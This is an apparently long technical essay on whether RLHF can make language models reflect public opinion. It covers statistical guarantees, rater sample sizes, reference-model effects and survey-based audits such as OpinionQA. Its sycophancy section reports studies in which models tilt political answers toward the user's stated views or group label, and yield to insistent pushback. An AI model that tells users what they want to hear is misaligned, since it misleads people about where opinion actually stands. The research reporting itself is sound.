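Suppose the raters match the population, their choices record their views, and the scores preserve how people divide on every prompt the raters judged. The argument for a guarantee still needs its fourth premise, that training extends this result to all prompts, including those no rater saw. RLHF maximizes an average over prompts, so a model can score very well on average and still fail on the questions people disagree about.

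### What an average can hide

Suppose all of a city's residents want the same answer to 90 of 100 prompts, and split into two equal halves on the other 10, with the same people on the same side each time. A model that always gives the answer one half prefers satisfies that half on all 100 prompts and the other half on 90. Average satisfaction is 95 percent, although half the city never gets the answer it wants on the disputed prompts. A model that gave each half its preferred answer on five of the disputed prompts would also average 95 percent, so the average doesn't distinguish a fair model from one that always favors the same half.

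Errors about groups can cancel too. A population's opinion is the average of its groups' opinions, weighted by their size, and many combinations of group opinions give the same average. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, a model swaps the opinions of two equally sized groups and still matches the whole population. Errors can also cancel across prompts. If a model overstates support for car-free streets by 20 points and understates support for a bridge toll by 20, it has no average lean for or against restricting cars, but it is wrong about both policies.

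The gap $d(x)$ in an average guarantee avoids cancellation across prompts, because it counts an error in either direction as positive. Such a guarantee does limit how common large errors are. If the average gap is at most $\varepsilon$, then for any size of gap $t$,

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\big[d(x) \ge t\big] \le \frac{\varepsilon}{t}$$

If the average gap is 2 points, for example, the gap can be 20 points or more on at most a tenth of prompts. But contested questions could easily make up less than a tenth of what people ask a chatbot, so the model could be 20 points off on every one of them and still meet the guarantee.

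### New responses, new prompts and new people

Even a very large dataset covers few of the cases a model will meet. When a resident asks about something no rater considered, such as a bridge toll, the reward model has to generalise in all three ways that Halpern and colleagues describe. It must score responses nobody compared, to a prompt nobody judged, on behalf of people who mostly weren't raters. A pool of raters that represents the city's views on car-free streets may also fail to represent its views on tolls, for instance if too few raters live across the river.

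A reward model can say something about new cases only because it uses the same parameters for all of them. This is also how it can go wrong. As an extreme case, take a reward model with a single parameter $w$, which it adds to the score of any response that favours restricting cars. Suppose that 70 percent of raters prefer the restrictive response on car-free streets, 40 percent prefer it on the toll, and the data contain equally many comparisons of each kind. The loss is lowest when

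$$\sigma(w) = \frac{0.7 + 0.4}{2} = 0.55$$

The reward model therefore predicts 55 percent support for both policies. Its average prediction is correct, but it is off by 15 points on each prompt, and it gives the minority's response the higher score on the toll. Collecting more comparisons would not correct these errors.

Real reward models have billions of parameters and can presumably distinguish a toll from a street closure, but they will still treat some prompts as more alike than people do. Training fits one set of parameters to all the comparisons together. Halpern and colleagues explain that common kinds of comparison, or those with a large effect on the loss, can dominate the result.

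### How many raters one prompt needs

A developer could try to avoid relying on similar prompts by measuring opinion on each prompt separately. To estimate a share $p$ to within a margin $m$, with 95 percent confidence, takes a random sample of about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\; p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

people. For an even split and a margin of 5 points, that comes to 385 raters. With ten raters the margin is about 31 points either way, so a result of six to four is compatible with a large majority on either side. Ten random raters will also include nobody from a 20 percent minority about 11 percent of the time, since $0.8^{10} \approx 0.107$.

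OpenAI would have needed 12.7 million judgments to have 385 raters judge each of the 33,000 prompts it used for InstructGPT's reward model. With 385 raters per prompt, the roughly one million preference pairs in the Tülu 3 recipe would cover only about 2,600 prompts, even if people had judged them all. Community Alignment is unusual in having at least ten raters for each of 2,582 prompts, but ten is still far too few to secure representation for each prompt.

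Guarantees about groups require even more people. A random sample of 385 would include about 77 members of a 20 percent minority, which is only enough to estimate the split within that minority to within 11 percentage points. Wu and Bodhwani warn that dividing a population more finely adds this kind of sampling uncertainty.

A 95 percent margin also fails for about one prompt in 20. To be 95 percent confident that the estimates for 1,000 prompts are all within 5 points, a developer would need about 1,650 raters per prompt. Those ratings still wouldn't cover prompts outside the dataset, so a guarantee for every prompt has to rely partly on generalisation. If people divide in the same way on several prompts, a reward model can pool the ratings, and each prompt needs far fewer raters. But a handful of ratings per prompt won't show whether people do divide in the same way.

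### The pull of the reference model

Accurate scores for every prompt would still not make the model's answers match public opinion, because training also keeps the model close to the reference model. How strong this pull is follows from the formula for the optimal model. For a single prompt, the objective is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

DPO rewrites the score $r(y)$ in terms of the optimal model $\pi^*$ and the constant $Z$ that makes its probabilities add up to one. Putting that expression into the objective cancels the reference probabilities and leaves

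$$\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best possible model. For any two responses $a$ and $b$, it follows that

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\; e^{\,(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

Training multiplies the reference model's odds. Suppose a developer builds a chatbot for a rural district from a reference model that opposes car-free streets in only 1 percent of its responses. Suppose also that opposing responses have a scaled advantage of 2, meaning they score $2\beta$ higher than all other responses. With $\beta = 1$, this means that 88 percent of raters prefer the opposing response. Training multiplies the odds of opposition, initially 1 to 99, by $e^2$, or about 7.4, so the trained model opposes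 car-free streets about 7 percent of the time.

Lowering $\beta$ to about 0.30 would bring opposition up to 88 percent on this prompt, but the developer sets one value of $\beta$ for all prompts. On another prompt with the same gap in scores, where the reference model gives both views equally often, $\beta = 1$ produces the right figure, 88 percent, while $\beta = 0.30$ produces 99.9 percent, so no single value suits both prompts. If the reference model never gives a particular view, no value of $\beta$ will introduce it.

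### What the theory does promise for each prompt

The complaint about averages does not apply if a model can adjust its response to each prompt without affecting any other, because maximizing the average over prompts then also maximizes the objective on each one. Gölz and colleagues rely on this in their work on distortion (the average satisfaction that a training method can lose). They analyse one prompt at a time, assuming the model is flexible enough to do the best thing on each, and set aside the problem of inferring preferences on one prompt from preferences on similar ones.

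Under these conditions, with unlimited comparisons and a free choice of score for every response, there is a result for each prompt. Halpern and colleagues show that

$$\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} > \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x)} \iff \mathrm{Borda}(y) > \mathrm{Borda}(y')$$

where the Borda score is a response's average win rate against the alternatives. Training always gives the larger proportional boost to the response with the higher Borda score. It is a real guarantee for each prompt, but it concerns the direction of change. The chatbot for the rural district satisfies it, since opposing responses became seven times as common while the others became slightly rarer. It still gives the majority's view only 7 percent of the time.

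### When people and prompts are both samples

Developers never have unlimited comparisons, so it matters what a finite sample can establish. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, treats this as a problem in statistical learning. The data are a random sample of pairs, each consisting of one issue and one person's opinion on it. In the simplest version, every issue has two possible outcomes. A candidate model $C$ picks an outcome $C(i)$ for each issue $i$, and its utility is the share of people who agree with its choice, averaged over issues:

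$$U(C) = \mathbb{E}_{i}\big[\text{share of people who prefer } C(i) \text{ on issue } i\big]$$

Qiu shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every candidate's agreement with the sample is within $\varepsilon$ of its agreement with the population, provided the sample contains at least

$$\frac{c}{\varepsilon^2}\, V\left(\log V + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

pairs. Here $c$ is a constant and $V$ is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how flexible the candidates are. It is the largest number of issues on which the candidates can, between them, produce every possible combination of answers. The candidate that does best on the sample is then within $2\varepsilon$ of the best possible.

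A large, random dataset could be enough to guarantee representation on average, even if each person judged responses to a different prompt. The formula doesn't require 385 opinions on each issue, or even two.

The conditions are demanding, though. Both people and issues have to be random draws from the right distributions, which no existing rater pool achieves. A large language model can produce so many combinations of answers that $V$ is probably enormous, and the required sample with it. (Bounds of this kind are often too pessimistic about neural networks, so real models may need less.)

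Qiu's utility is also an average over issues, and maximizing it can be bad for a minority. If the two sides in the 100-prompt example make up 51 and 49 percent of the city, always siding with the 51 percent gives a utility of 95.1 percent, while taking turns gives 95.0 percent. The theorem would therefore help a developer find the model that sides against 49 percent of residents in every dispute.

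The results are weaker when an issue has more than two outcomes. Qiu's bound for rules that score the outcomes applies only to a finite set of issues, and the required sample grows in proportion to the number of issues. There is also an impossibility theorem in the tradition of Kenneth Arrow's 1951 proof that no voting rule can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. It shows that no mechanism that may choose any ranking on any issue can satisfy probabilistic versions of all three of these requirements: respecting unanimous preferences, ranking two outcomes without regard to irrelevant alternatives, and converging.

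### When the model cannot tell prompts apart

More data would bring a developer closer to Qiu's ideal, but Zhao, Dai and Awasthi argue in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) that even unlimited, error-free comparisons can produce a poor model. They treat prompts as the voters and the model's strategies for responding as the candidates, so their argument doesn't depend on people disagreeing.

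They assume that a model learns a fixed set of strategies before preference training, which then only teaches it which strategy to use on which prompt. The model sorts prompts by an internal representation, and there are far more prompts than it can tell apart. Prompts it confuses have to share a strategy. One of their examples has three such prompts and three strategies. With specific numbers filled in, it looks like this:

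| Strategy | Value on prompt 1 | Value on prompt 2 | Value on prompt 3 | Total value | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3 |

A strategy earns two Borda points for coming first on a prompt and one for coming second. RLHF selects A, which is worthless on prompt 3, even though C has a higher average value and does reasonably well on every prompt. This happens because C never comes first, and comparisons don't record how narrowly it loses.

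Zhao and colleagues generalise this to any starting model and any method of learning from comparisons. For every such pair, some set of values makes the trained model fall short of the best achievable one by a factor that grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of strategies.

How much this matters for viewpoints is uncertain. The theorem shows that a bad case exists, but it doesn't show that contested political questions are one. The paper is mainly about reasoning tasks, where cautious strategies often resemble C. Researchers also disagree about whether preference training only redirects existing abilities, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. A model can surely tell most political questions apart, but it might have more trouble when a difference matters to voters and barely shows in the wording, such as whether "the new parking scheme" exempts people with disabilities.

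The problem also has a remedy in theory. Zhao and colleagues point to a voting method that combines comparisons with a small number of actual scores and keeps the loss below a constant factor, however many strategies there are. The number of scores it needs grows only with $(\log m)^2$.

### The claimed trilemma

A broader claim comes from Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, a position paper. They argue that no RLHF system can be representative, tractable and robust all at once. Tractable means that the data and computation required grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. Robust means that the model keeps a minimum average value for people under all but a fraction $\delta$ of disturbances, such as corrupted data or a change in the prompts. The claimed cost of being both representative and robust is at least of the order of

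$$\frac{\kappa\, 2^{d}}{\varepsilon^2\, n\, \delta}$$

operations, where $d$ is the number of dimensions of context. With 50 dimensions, $2^d$ is about $10^{15}$.

The paper's definition of representativeness is much weaker than the name suggests. If $V_h(\pi)$ is the value that person $h$ places on model $\pi$, and $\hat{V}(\pi)$ is the estimate from the reward model, then $\pi$ is $\varepsilon$-representative when

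$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_h[V_h(\pi)] - \hat{V}(\pi)\,\big| \le \varepsilon$$

The condition requires only an accurate estimate of people's average satisfaction. Suppose a language model always gives the view of a 70 percent majority, who value this at 1, while everyone else values it at 0. The average is 0.7. If the reward model estimates 0.7, the error is zero and the language model counts as perfectly representative, although it never expresses the minority's view. Each $V_h$ is also a rating of the language model as a whole, so the definition can't support a guarantee for each prompt.

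Other parts of the argument are hard to accept as they stand. If $n$ is the size of the population, as it appears to be, the claimed cost falls as the population grows, but Sahoo and colleagues describe it as rising. They also write that developers typically collect 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons, but InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts, with at least six pairs each, already yielded nearly 200,000.

The work required could plausibly grow exponentially with the number of contextual features if every combination of them might call for an unrelated answer, but most combinations don't, which is why language models are useful. Sahoo and colleagues suggest ways around the limit, such as concentrating on about 30 core values or testing against 100 realistic disturbances. The tension they describe may well exist, since a more varied pool of raters makes the data noisier, but the trilemma doesn't establish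 that reflecting one country's views on ordinary prompts is infeasible.

### The same question from different people

A guarantee for each prompt also has to define what a prompt is. "Should the city close more streets to cars?" and "As a shop owner who relies on deliveries, I'm worried. Should the city close more streets to cars?" are different inputs to a language model, which may answer them differently. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with whoever is asking "sycophancy."

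Sycophancy can make a model look representative. Let $v$ be the view that a user has voiced. The model's overall frequency of answer $y$ is then

$$P_M(y \mid x) = \sum_v P(v)\, P_M(y \mid x, v)$$

Suppose every resident states a view on car-free streets and the model always agrees. Its answers then split 50, 30 and 20 percent, just as the residents do, but no resident hears a view other than their own. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) makes the general point that pluralism can exist across all users and still be absent from every conversation. Each resident's own view is arguably represented, but a resident who wants to know where the city stands would be misled.

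Models' answers shift a good deal depending on who is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 500 survey questions on which US Democrats and Republicans differ sharply. With no information about the user, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70 to 77 percent of questions. That figure fell to between 14 and 43 percent when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican and rose to between 85 and 93 percent when the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat. An introduction from a university researcher made almost no difference, so the models were reacting to the user's stated politics.

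The shift to the right was much larger than the shift to the left. Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that models already assume a left-leaning user unless told otherwise. When the models were asked which answer the unidentified user wanted to hear, 75 percent of their picks were the answer Democrats favoured. The models that initially leaned furthest left also moved furthest right, which they take as a sign of accommodation. That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from six models and each model's starting point is used to calculate both its initial lean and its shift.

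A user's stated opinion can affect a model's responses quite differently from the user's identity. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 450 policy dilemmas, giving them an opinion, a political label, both or neither. Three other language models scored the responses from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). Llama 3.3 70B's responses were 10.3 points further right when it was given a right-leaning opinion than when it was given a left-leaning one. The difference was 1.1 points for Qwen3-32B, while Kimi K2.5 moved against the opinion by 5.2 points. Labels had almost the reverse pattern, moving Kimi K2.5 by 15.8 points and Llama by only 4.6.

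Labels can even override what the user has written. When a user labelled as a committed conservative argued for a left-leaning position, Kimi K2.5's response moved 6.9 points to the right. Such a response reflects a stereotype of the user's group rather than the views of the user or the public. The exact sizes of these shifts are uncertain because the AI judges agreed only moderately with people in a check of 100 responses.

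This can happen even when users don't state their politics. In the experiments for *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), models inferred users' political views from their earlier conversations, and users tended to rate the inferences as somewhat or very accurate.

The products people use behave less uniformly. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment of 7,500 conversations with six AI systems. In each, a scripted user revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk, asked a question, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT agreed with every kind of user, while Google's Gemma declined to take a position with anyone. Anthropic's Claude gave strongly conservative users a position 35 percent of the time, without agreeing with them, and almost never gave one to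 anyone else. xAI's Grok accommodated only conservatives. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems held the same position regardless of who asked. All six went along with the user on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so their restraint on politics reflects how developers built them rather than an inability to adapt.

Agreement may also depend on how strongly the user insists. Vishwarupe and colleagues wrote two-part conversations in which a user made a contestable claim and then repeated it insistently without offering a new reason. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view in 73.2 percent of 198 conversations, and GPT-4o did so in 81.4 percent of 100. The team describes the study as small and illustrative. Because it was a stress test, ordinary conversations probably produce fewer such shifts.

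These studies tested finished models, and Timoneda points out that outsiders usually can't tell which stage of development produced a given behaviour. A system prompt or a filter could be responsible as easily as RLHF. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), which examines how models adopt a user's political framing, cites more direct evidence from Perez and colleagues, whose work suggests that RLHF can strengthen a model's tendency to give the answer the user prefers. The likely reason is that raters often prefer responses that agree with them. In a dataset like PRISM, where most people judged responses to their own prompts, this preference would train the model to side with whoever is asking, even if the pool of raters were perfectly representative.

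Preference training can also reduce sycophancy if the data reward something else. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a model imagine the other people affected by a personal conflict and judge whether each could accept a response. They then trained it to prefer responses that everyone could accept. When the two parties to a conflict each told their own side, Qwen3-8B cleared both of them 62.9 percent of the time before training and 26.6 percent afterwards. Some of the remaining cases may be reasonable, since each narrator can leave out whatever they did wrong. The training made the model's answers more consistent between the two sides, but it did not bring in the views of actual people, because the model had invented the stakeholders.

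## What surveys show about the views in trained models

RLHF can produce a model whose answers resemble the public's even if it doesn't guarantee that they will. Researchers check for a resemblance by asking finished models opinion poll questions and comparing their answers with those of the people polled. Some have also tested models between training stages, which gives an idea of how much preference training contributes.

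### Turning a poll into a score

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) sets out a method that several later studies adapt. The team built a dataset called OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in 15 Pew Research Center polls of US adults, on subjects from guns to personal relationships. Each poll typically had thousands of respondents and recorded their demographic details, so the team could calculate how the whole country and each of 60 demographic groups answered each question.

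The model receives a question followed by lettered options. The researchers look up the probability it gives each letter as the next token, rather than having it write a reply. They leave out the option to refuse and rescale the other probabilities to add up to 1. If the remaining letters A, B and C have probabilities of 0.35, 0.10 and 0.05, the model's answer shares are 70, 20 and 10 percent.

Most poll options have an order, such as "A great deal" to "Not at all", and an answer one step away from the public's should count as a smaller error than one at the far end. Total variation distance ignores the order, so the team used the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement along the scale that turns one set of shares into the other. With $N$ options numbered in order, it is

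$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} \big|F_M(k) - F_H(k)\big|$$

where $F_M(k)$ is the share of the model's answers at option $k$ or lower, and $F_H(k)$ is the same share for people. The representativeness score is the average of $1 - W/(N-1)$ over all questions, so 1 is a perfect match.

In the car-free streets example, residents split 50, 30 and 20 percent between broad expansion, expansion with exemptions and current access, so their cumulative shares are 0.5 and 0.8. For a model that answers 70, 20 and 10 percent they are 0.7 and 0.9, so $W = 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3$, and the score on this question is $1 - 0.3/2 = 0.85$. Other models would score as follows:

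| Model's answers | Distance $W$ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, 20%, 10% | 0.3 | 0.85 |
| An even three-way split | 0.3 | 0.85 |
| Always broad expansion | 0.7 | 0.65 |
| Always expansion with exemptions | 0.7 | 0.65 |
| Always current access | 1.3 | 0.35 |

A model that picks at random scores as well here as one that puts the three positions in the right order, and better than one that always gives the most popular answer. A model with no information about public opinion can therefore score fairly high, and a model can score low because its answers are too concentrated, whichever side they take.

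### What OpinionQA found in 2023

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, with between 350 million and 178 billion parameters. Some were trained only to predict internet text, while others were trained further using human feedback. Each of the 60 groups resembled the country as a whole more closely than any model did. Most models' opinions differed from the population's about as much as Democrats' and Republicans' opinions on climate change differ from each other.

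OpenAI's models tuned on human feedback did worse than its base models. These are some of the scores for davinci, a base model, and text-davinci-003, which had RLHF:

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income below $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

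Among these groups, the base model came closest to people on low incomes and to moderates, and the tuned model came closest to liberals and people on high incomes. But the tuned model matched liberals less closely than the base model did, so RLHF did not move the model towards them. The tuned model matched conservatives even less closely than it matched liberals.

At least part of the fall occurred because the model concentrated its probability on single answers. text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on one option, and its answers implied 99 percent approval of President Joe Biden. On contentious topics, its answers came close to the most common answers of liberals and moderates, without the disagreement within either group. Training against a reward score with a weak penalty for distance from the original model would produce this kind of concentration, even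 if the raters had been evenly spread across the country's opinions.

The tuned OpenAI models leaned towards groups that were prominent among the InstructGPT raters, such as people with degrees. Almost none of those raters were 65 or over, and people of that age had low scores with every model. Santurkar and colleagues warn against inferring the raters' demographics from the results, since the data behind OpenAI's commercial models aren't public. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, because the tuned models had different kinds of further training. Tuned models didn't always score much lower than base models. For moderates, AI21's tuned model scored 0.804, and the company's similarly named base model scored 0.810.

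OpinionQA covers only the United States. GlobalOpinionQA, also from 2023, extends the comparison to other countries with questions from the World Values Survey and Pew's Global Attitudes Survey (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025, *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*).

### Asking a model to answer for a group

A model whose default responses match a group's views poorly might still express those views well when told to, as steerable pluralism requires. Santurkar and colleagues tested this with 22 groups and 500 contentious questions. They named the group in an earlier survey answer, in a short biography, or in an instruction to pretend to belong to it, and used the result from whichever method worked best on each question. Most models improved a little, but by similar amounts for most groups, so the groups they had represented worst remained behind.

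Later models were better at answering as a named group would, but only modestly. Suh and colleagues measured the Wasserstein distance between models' answers and those of 22 groups on OpinionQA, where a smaller distance means a closer match. An even split over the options had an average distance of 0.178. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters reached 0.173 with the best of three prompts, so naming the group gave it almost no advantage over an even split. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters reached 0.138. For comparison, samples drawn from the respondents differed from the full results by 0.031.

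### Which opinions reward models score highly

If human feedback shifts a model's opinions, the reward model should show some sign of it. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven openly available reward models on OpinionQA and on PRISM. The reward model scores each answer option $y$ to a question $x$, and the scores become shares through the formula

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\,r(x,y')}}$$

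The optimal language model would give these shares if its reference model chose all the options equally often and the penalty weight $\beta$ were 1. A different $\beta$ would spread the answers out or concentrate them, so the shares depend on the choice of $\beta$ as well as on the reward model.

How well the shares matched people's opinions depended mostly on the reward model. On PRISM, which needed a distance measure for unordered options, the scores for all respondents together ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. The ranking of groups by how well their opinions were matched was more consistent across reward models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.05 for citizenship.

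Elle takes the stable order of the groups as a sign that reward models consistently favour some groups' opinions. The models' opinions were closest to those of people in the American South with less formal education, which is hard to reconcile with the liberal, educated lean of OpenAI's tuned models in 2023. One possible explanation is that some reward models barely distinguish between the answer options and so split their preference almost evenly among them. An almost even split is closest to the groups that disagree most among themselves, so several such models would rank the groups alike without having learned anyone's opinions.

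Describing a group in the prompt hardly helped, and most reward models matched the group better without the description. Elle tested the reward models directly and didn't train any language models with them, so the study can't show how much of any lean would reach a chatbot's users. Most of its data also date from the third quarter of 2024.

### Which stage of training shifts a model's views

The political lean may already be present before anyone collects human preferences. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training data of three open model families and had language models classify the documents. About 5 percent of documents were political in the data for pre-training, the first and largest stage, and about 2.5 percent in the data for later stages. Among the political documents, left-leaning ones outnumbered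 right-leaning ones in every collection, by ratios ranging from 1.7 to 1 up to 6.3 to 1. The highest ratio was in the worked examples used for supervised fine-tuning of OLMo 3, an open model. OLMo 3's preference data had a ratio of 4.5 to 1.

Across eight policy issues, the stances in the data correlated with those in the models' answers at 0.88. The correlation was already present in most base models and persisted through later training. A correlation over eight issues can't establish which data mattered, particularly when the different collections contain such similar stances. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) found no significant correlation between an earlier OLMo's political leaning and its preference data, but this is weak evidence against an effect because the data contained relevant documents for only 10 of the 32 cases examined.

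Comparing a model before and after each training stage is more informative. In *Value Drifts* (2025), Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and saved copies during training. They gave each copy 550 questions based on PRISM, such as whether to stop immigration, with no fixed answer choices. GPT-4o then classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral on the topic.

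Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' views quickly and often by a lot, although neither of the two datasets was meant to teach opinions. When the smallest Llama model was trained on real conversations with GPT-3.5, its share of neutral responses on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. When it was trained on model-generated examples of general tasks, its neutral share barely changed and its share of supportive responses rose by 15 points.

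Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference training then changed little. Some of their own figures suggest otherwise. After training on UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, support changed by these amounts:

| Topic | RLHF with a reward model | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 points | +7 points | +11 points |
| Immigration | +11 points | +2 points | +18 points |
| Climate change | +20 points | +1 point | +27 points |

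SimPO is similar to DPO but doesn't use a reference model. A rise of 27 points is more than minimal, although most of it came from answers that had been neutral. UltraFeedback also contains judgments by AI models, so these figures are better evidence of the effect of preference training in general than of the effect of human raters.

Where the shifts were small, it was probably because the two responses in a pair usually took the same stance and differed in tone or length. Bhatia and colleagues tested this by generating pairs in which the responses took opposite sides. When the data always favoured the supportive response, DPO raised the small Llama model's support for immigration by 53 points. RLHF with a reward model did not change its support, which the team attributes to the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Preference data can therefore change a model's stance a great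 deal if the paired responses differ in stance, but the outcome also depends on the training method.

A trained model may not reproduce the proportions of opinions in its training data, even when the developer knows exactly which opinions the data contains. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) tested this in a controlled experiment, using OpinionQA questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. The researchers trained three base models on 11 mixtures of the two groups' answers, ranging from entirely one group's to entirely the other's. They used five sequences of training methods. Each began with supervised fine-tuning, and most then added DPO, reinforcement learning, or both.

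To measure the result, Liu and colleagues counted how often a model's answer matched each group's majority:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of questions on which the model gave the first and the second group's majority answer. If 70 percent of the training answers are the Democratic ones, a model that copied the mixture would have an agreement of 0.7 with Democrats. On reworded versions of the training questions, the models favored one group more strongly than the mixture did, with all five sequences. Counting only a model's most probable answer could exaggerate this effect, but it persisted in an analysis of the full answer probabilities. The effect was weaker when models reasoned before answering.

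On questions that the training data didn't cover, the models moved in the same direction but not as far. Agreement tracked the first group's share of the answers between 30 and 70 percent, then levelled off. So the same data moved the models past the intended balance on some questions and not far enough on others.

Balanced data didn't reliably undo an existing lean. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a nearly even mixture could bring agreement back to about 0.5 from any starting point. DPO on balanced data left models near where they began, so correcting a strong lean took a clear majority of opposing answers. Some training sequences that included reinforcement learning couldn't correct certain leans with any mixture. This fits the earlier result that preference training multiplies the reference model's odds, so a pool of raters that mirrors the public won't necessarily produce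 a model that reflects the public's views.

These experiments trained models on the majority answers to survey questions, without using raters. They test what training does with a known set of opinions, but not whether raters' choices would have recorded those opinions correctly.

### Training on the poll results themselves

If the aim is to match a poll, a developer can skip choices between responses and train on the poll. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, did this with 1,506 OpinionQA questions and a Llama 3.2 model of 1 billion parameters. For each question, training reduces

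$$-\sum_y P_H(y \mid x)\, \log P_M(y \mid x)$$

where $P_H$ is the share of people who gave answer $y$ and $P_M$ is the model's probability for it. The sum is smallest when the two are equal for every answer. For the car-free streets question, the ideal model would answer 50, 30 and 20 percent.

Training reduced the average Wasserstein distance from 0.22 to 0.12 on the questions used for training and 0.13 on questions held back, so the improvement carried over almost completely to new questions from the same polls. Part of the improvement came from spreading the answers out. Jo also adjusted the original model's temperature by one fixed amount for all questions, which can't change the order of the options. That alone reduced the distance to 0.17, more than half of the improvement, without teaching the model anything about opinion on particular questions.

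Jo also trained the model on one topic at a time and tested it on the others. Training on almost any topic brought the model closer to public opinion on every other topic. The gains were largest between related topics, such as from politics to trust in institutions. The gains between less related topics may again have occurred because training made the model's answers less concentrated in general.

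After training on poll questions, the model did worse on most of the reported subjects from a test of general knowledge. Jo also trained it on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, where people reply in a few words of their own. After this training, the average total variation distance on new questions was still 0.67, where 1 means no overlap, and the model began telling jokes without their punchlines.

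Suh and colleagues trained larger models on 3,229 Pew questions, naming a group in each prompt, and then tested them on the General Social Survey, which is run by a different organisation. Training reduced the average distance between the survey results and the answers of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 from 0.160 to 0.096. Samples of the respondents differed from the full results by 0.033, so training removed about half of the avoidable error. This is more than prompting achieved, but it is an average over questions and groups, and the errors on some of them could be much larger.

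### What a poll score can miss

In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 43 models with US voters on 46 questions from a large election survey, and with legislators and Supreme Court justices on bills and cases. Models that looked moderate on average often held strongly partisan positions that offset one another. A model might be to the left of strong Democrats on one issue and to the right of strong Republicans on another.

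The wording of a question and the order of its options can also change a model's answer. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with other prompts and shuffled options, and their conclusions held. Aldahoul and colleagues found that shuffling the options made little difference to most models' answers, except those of the smallest model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, which is the size Jo trained. To guard against these effects, Ceron and colleagues gave each model 72 versions of each policy statement, including negated and reversed ones, and sampled 30 answers to each.

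It is less clear whether multiple-choice answers predict what a model writes in conversation. Santurkar and colleagues left this open, and Jo's experiment gives a reason to doubt it. Jo asked the model eight open questions, including its thoughts on the death penalty and universal healthcare, 100 times each before and after training it on the poll. Its answers to these questions showed no discernible difference, although its multiple-choice answers had moved much closer to the public's. The training apparently changed little besides the probabilities of the option letters.

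Models' longer responses lean in the same general direction. In English, almost all of 21 models leaned towards secular and self-expression values when they answered everyday prompts in their own words. *PoliticsBench* (2026) put eight models through role-play scenarios with several turns and scored them from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). All except Grok scored between 19 and 39. These results support the claim that many models lean left, but they can't show how far the models are from the public without human answers to the same prompts.

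Two models with the same score can also respond differently when told to give one party's answers. Liu and colleagues compared Llama models that agreed about equally with Democrats and Republicans. They told each model to disregard earlier instructions and give the answer of the party it agreed with slightly less. Models that had been balanced since their first stage of training switched answers on 58 percent of the questions where they had given the other party's answer. Models that began with a Republican or Democratic lean and became balanced through one further stage switched answers on only 7 and 5 percent, respectively.

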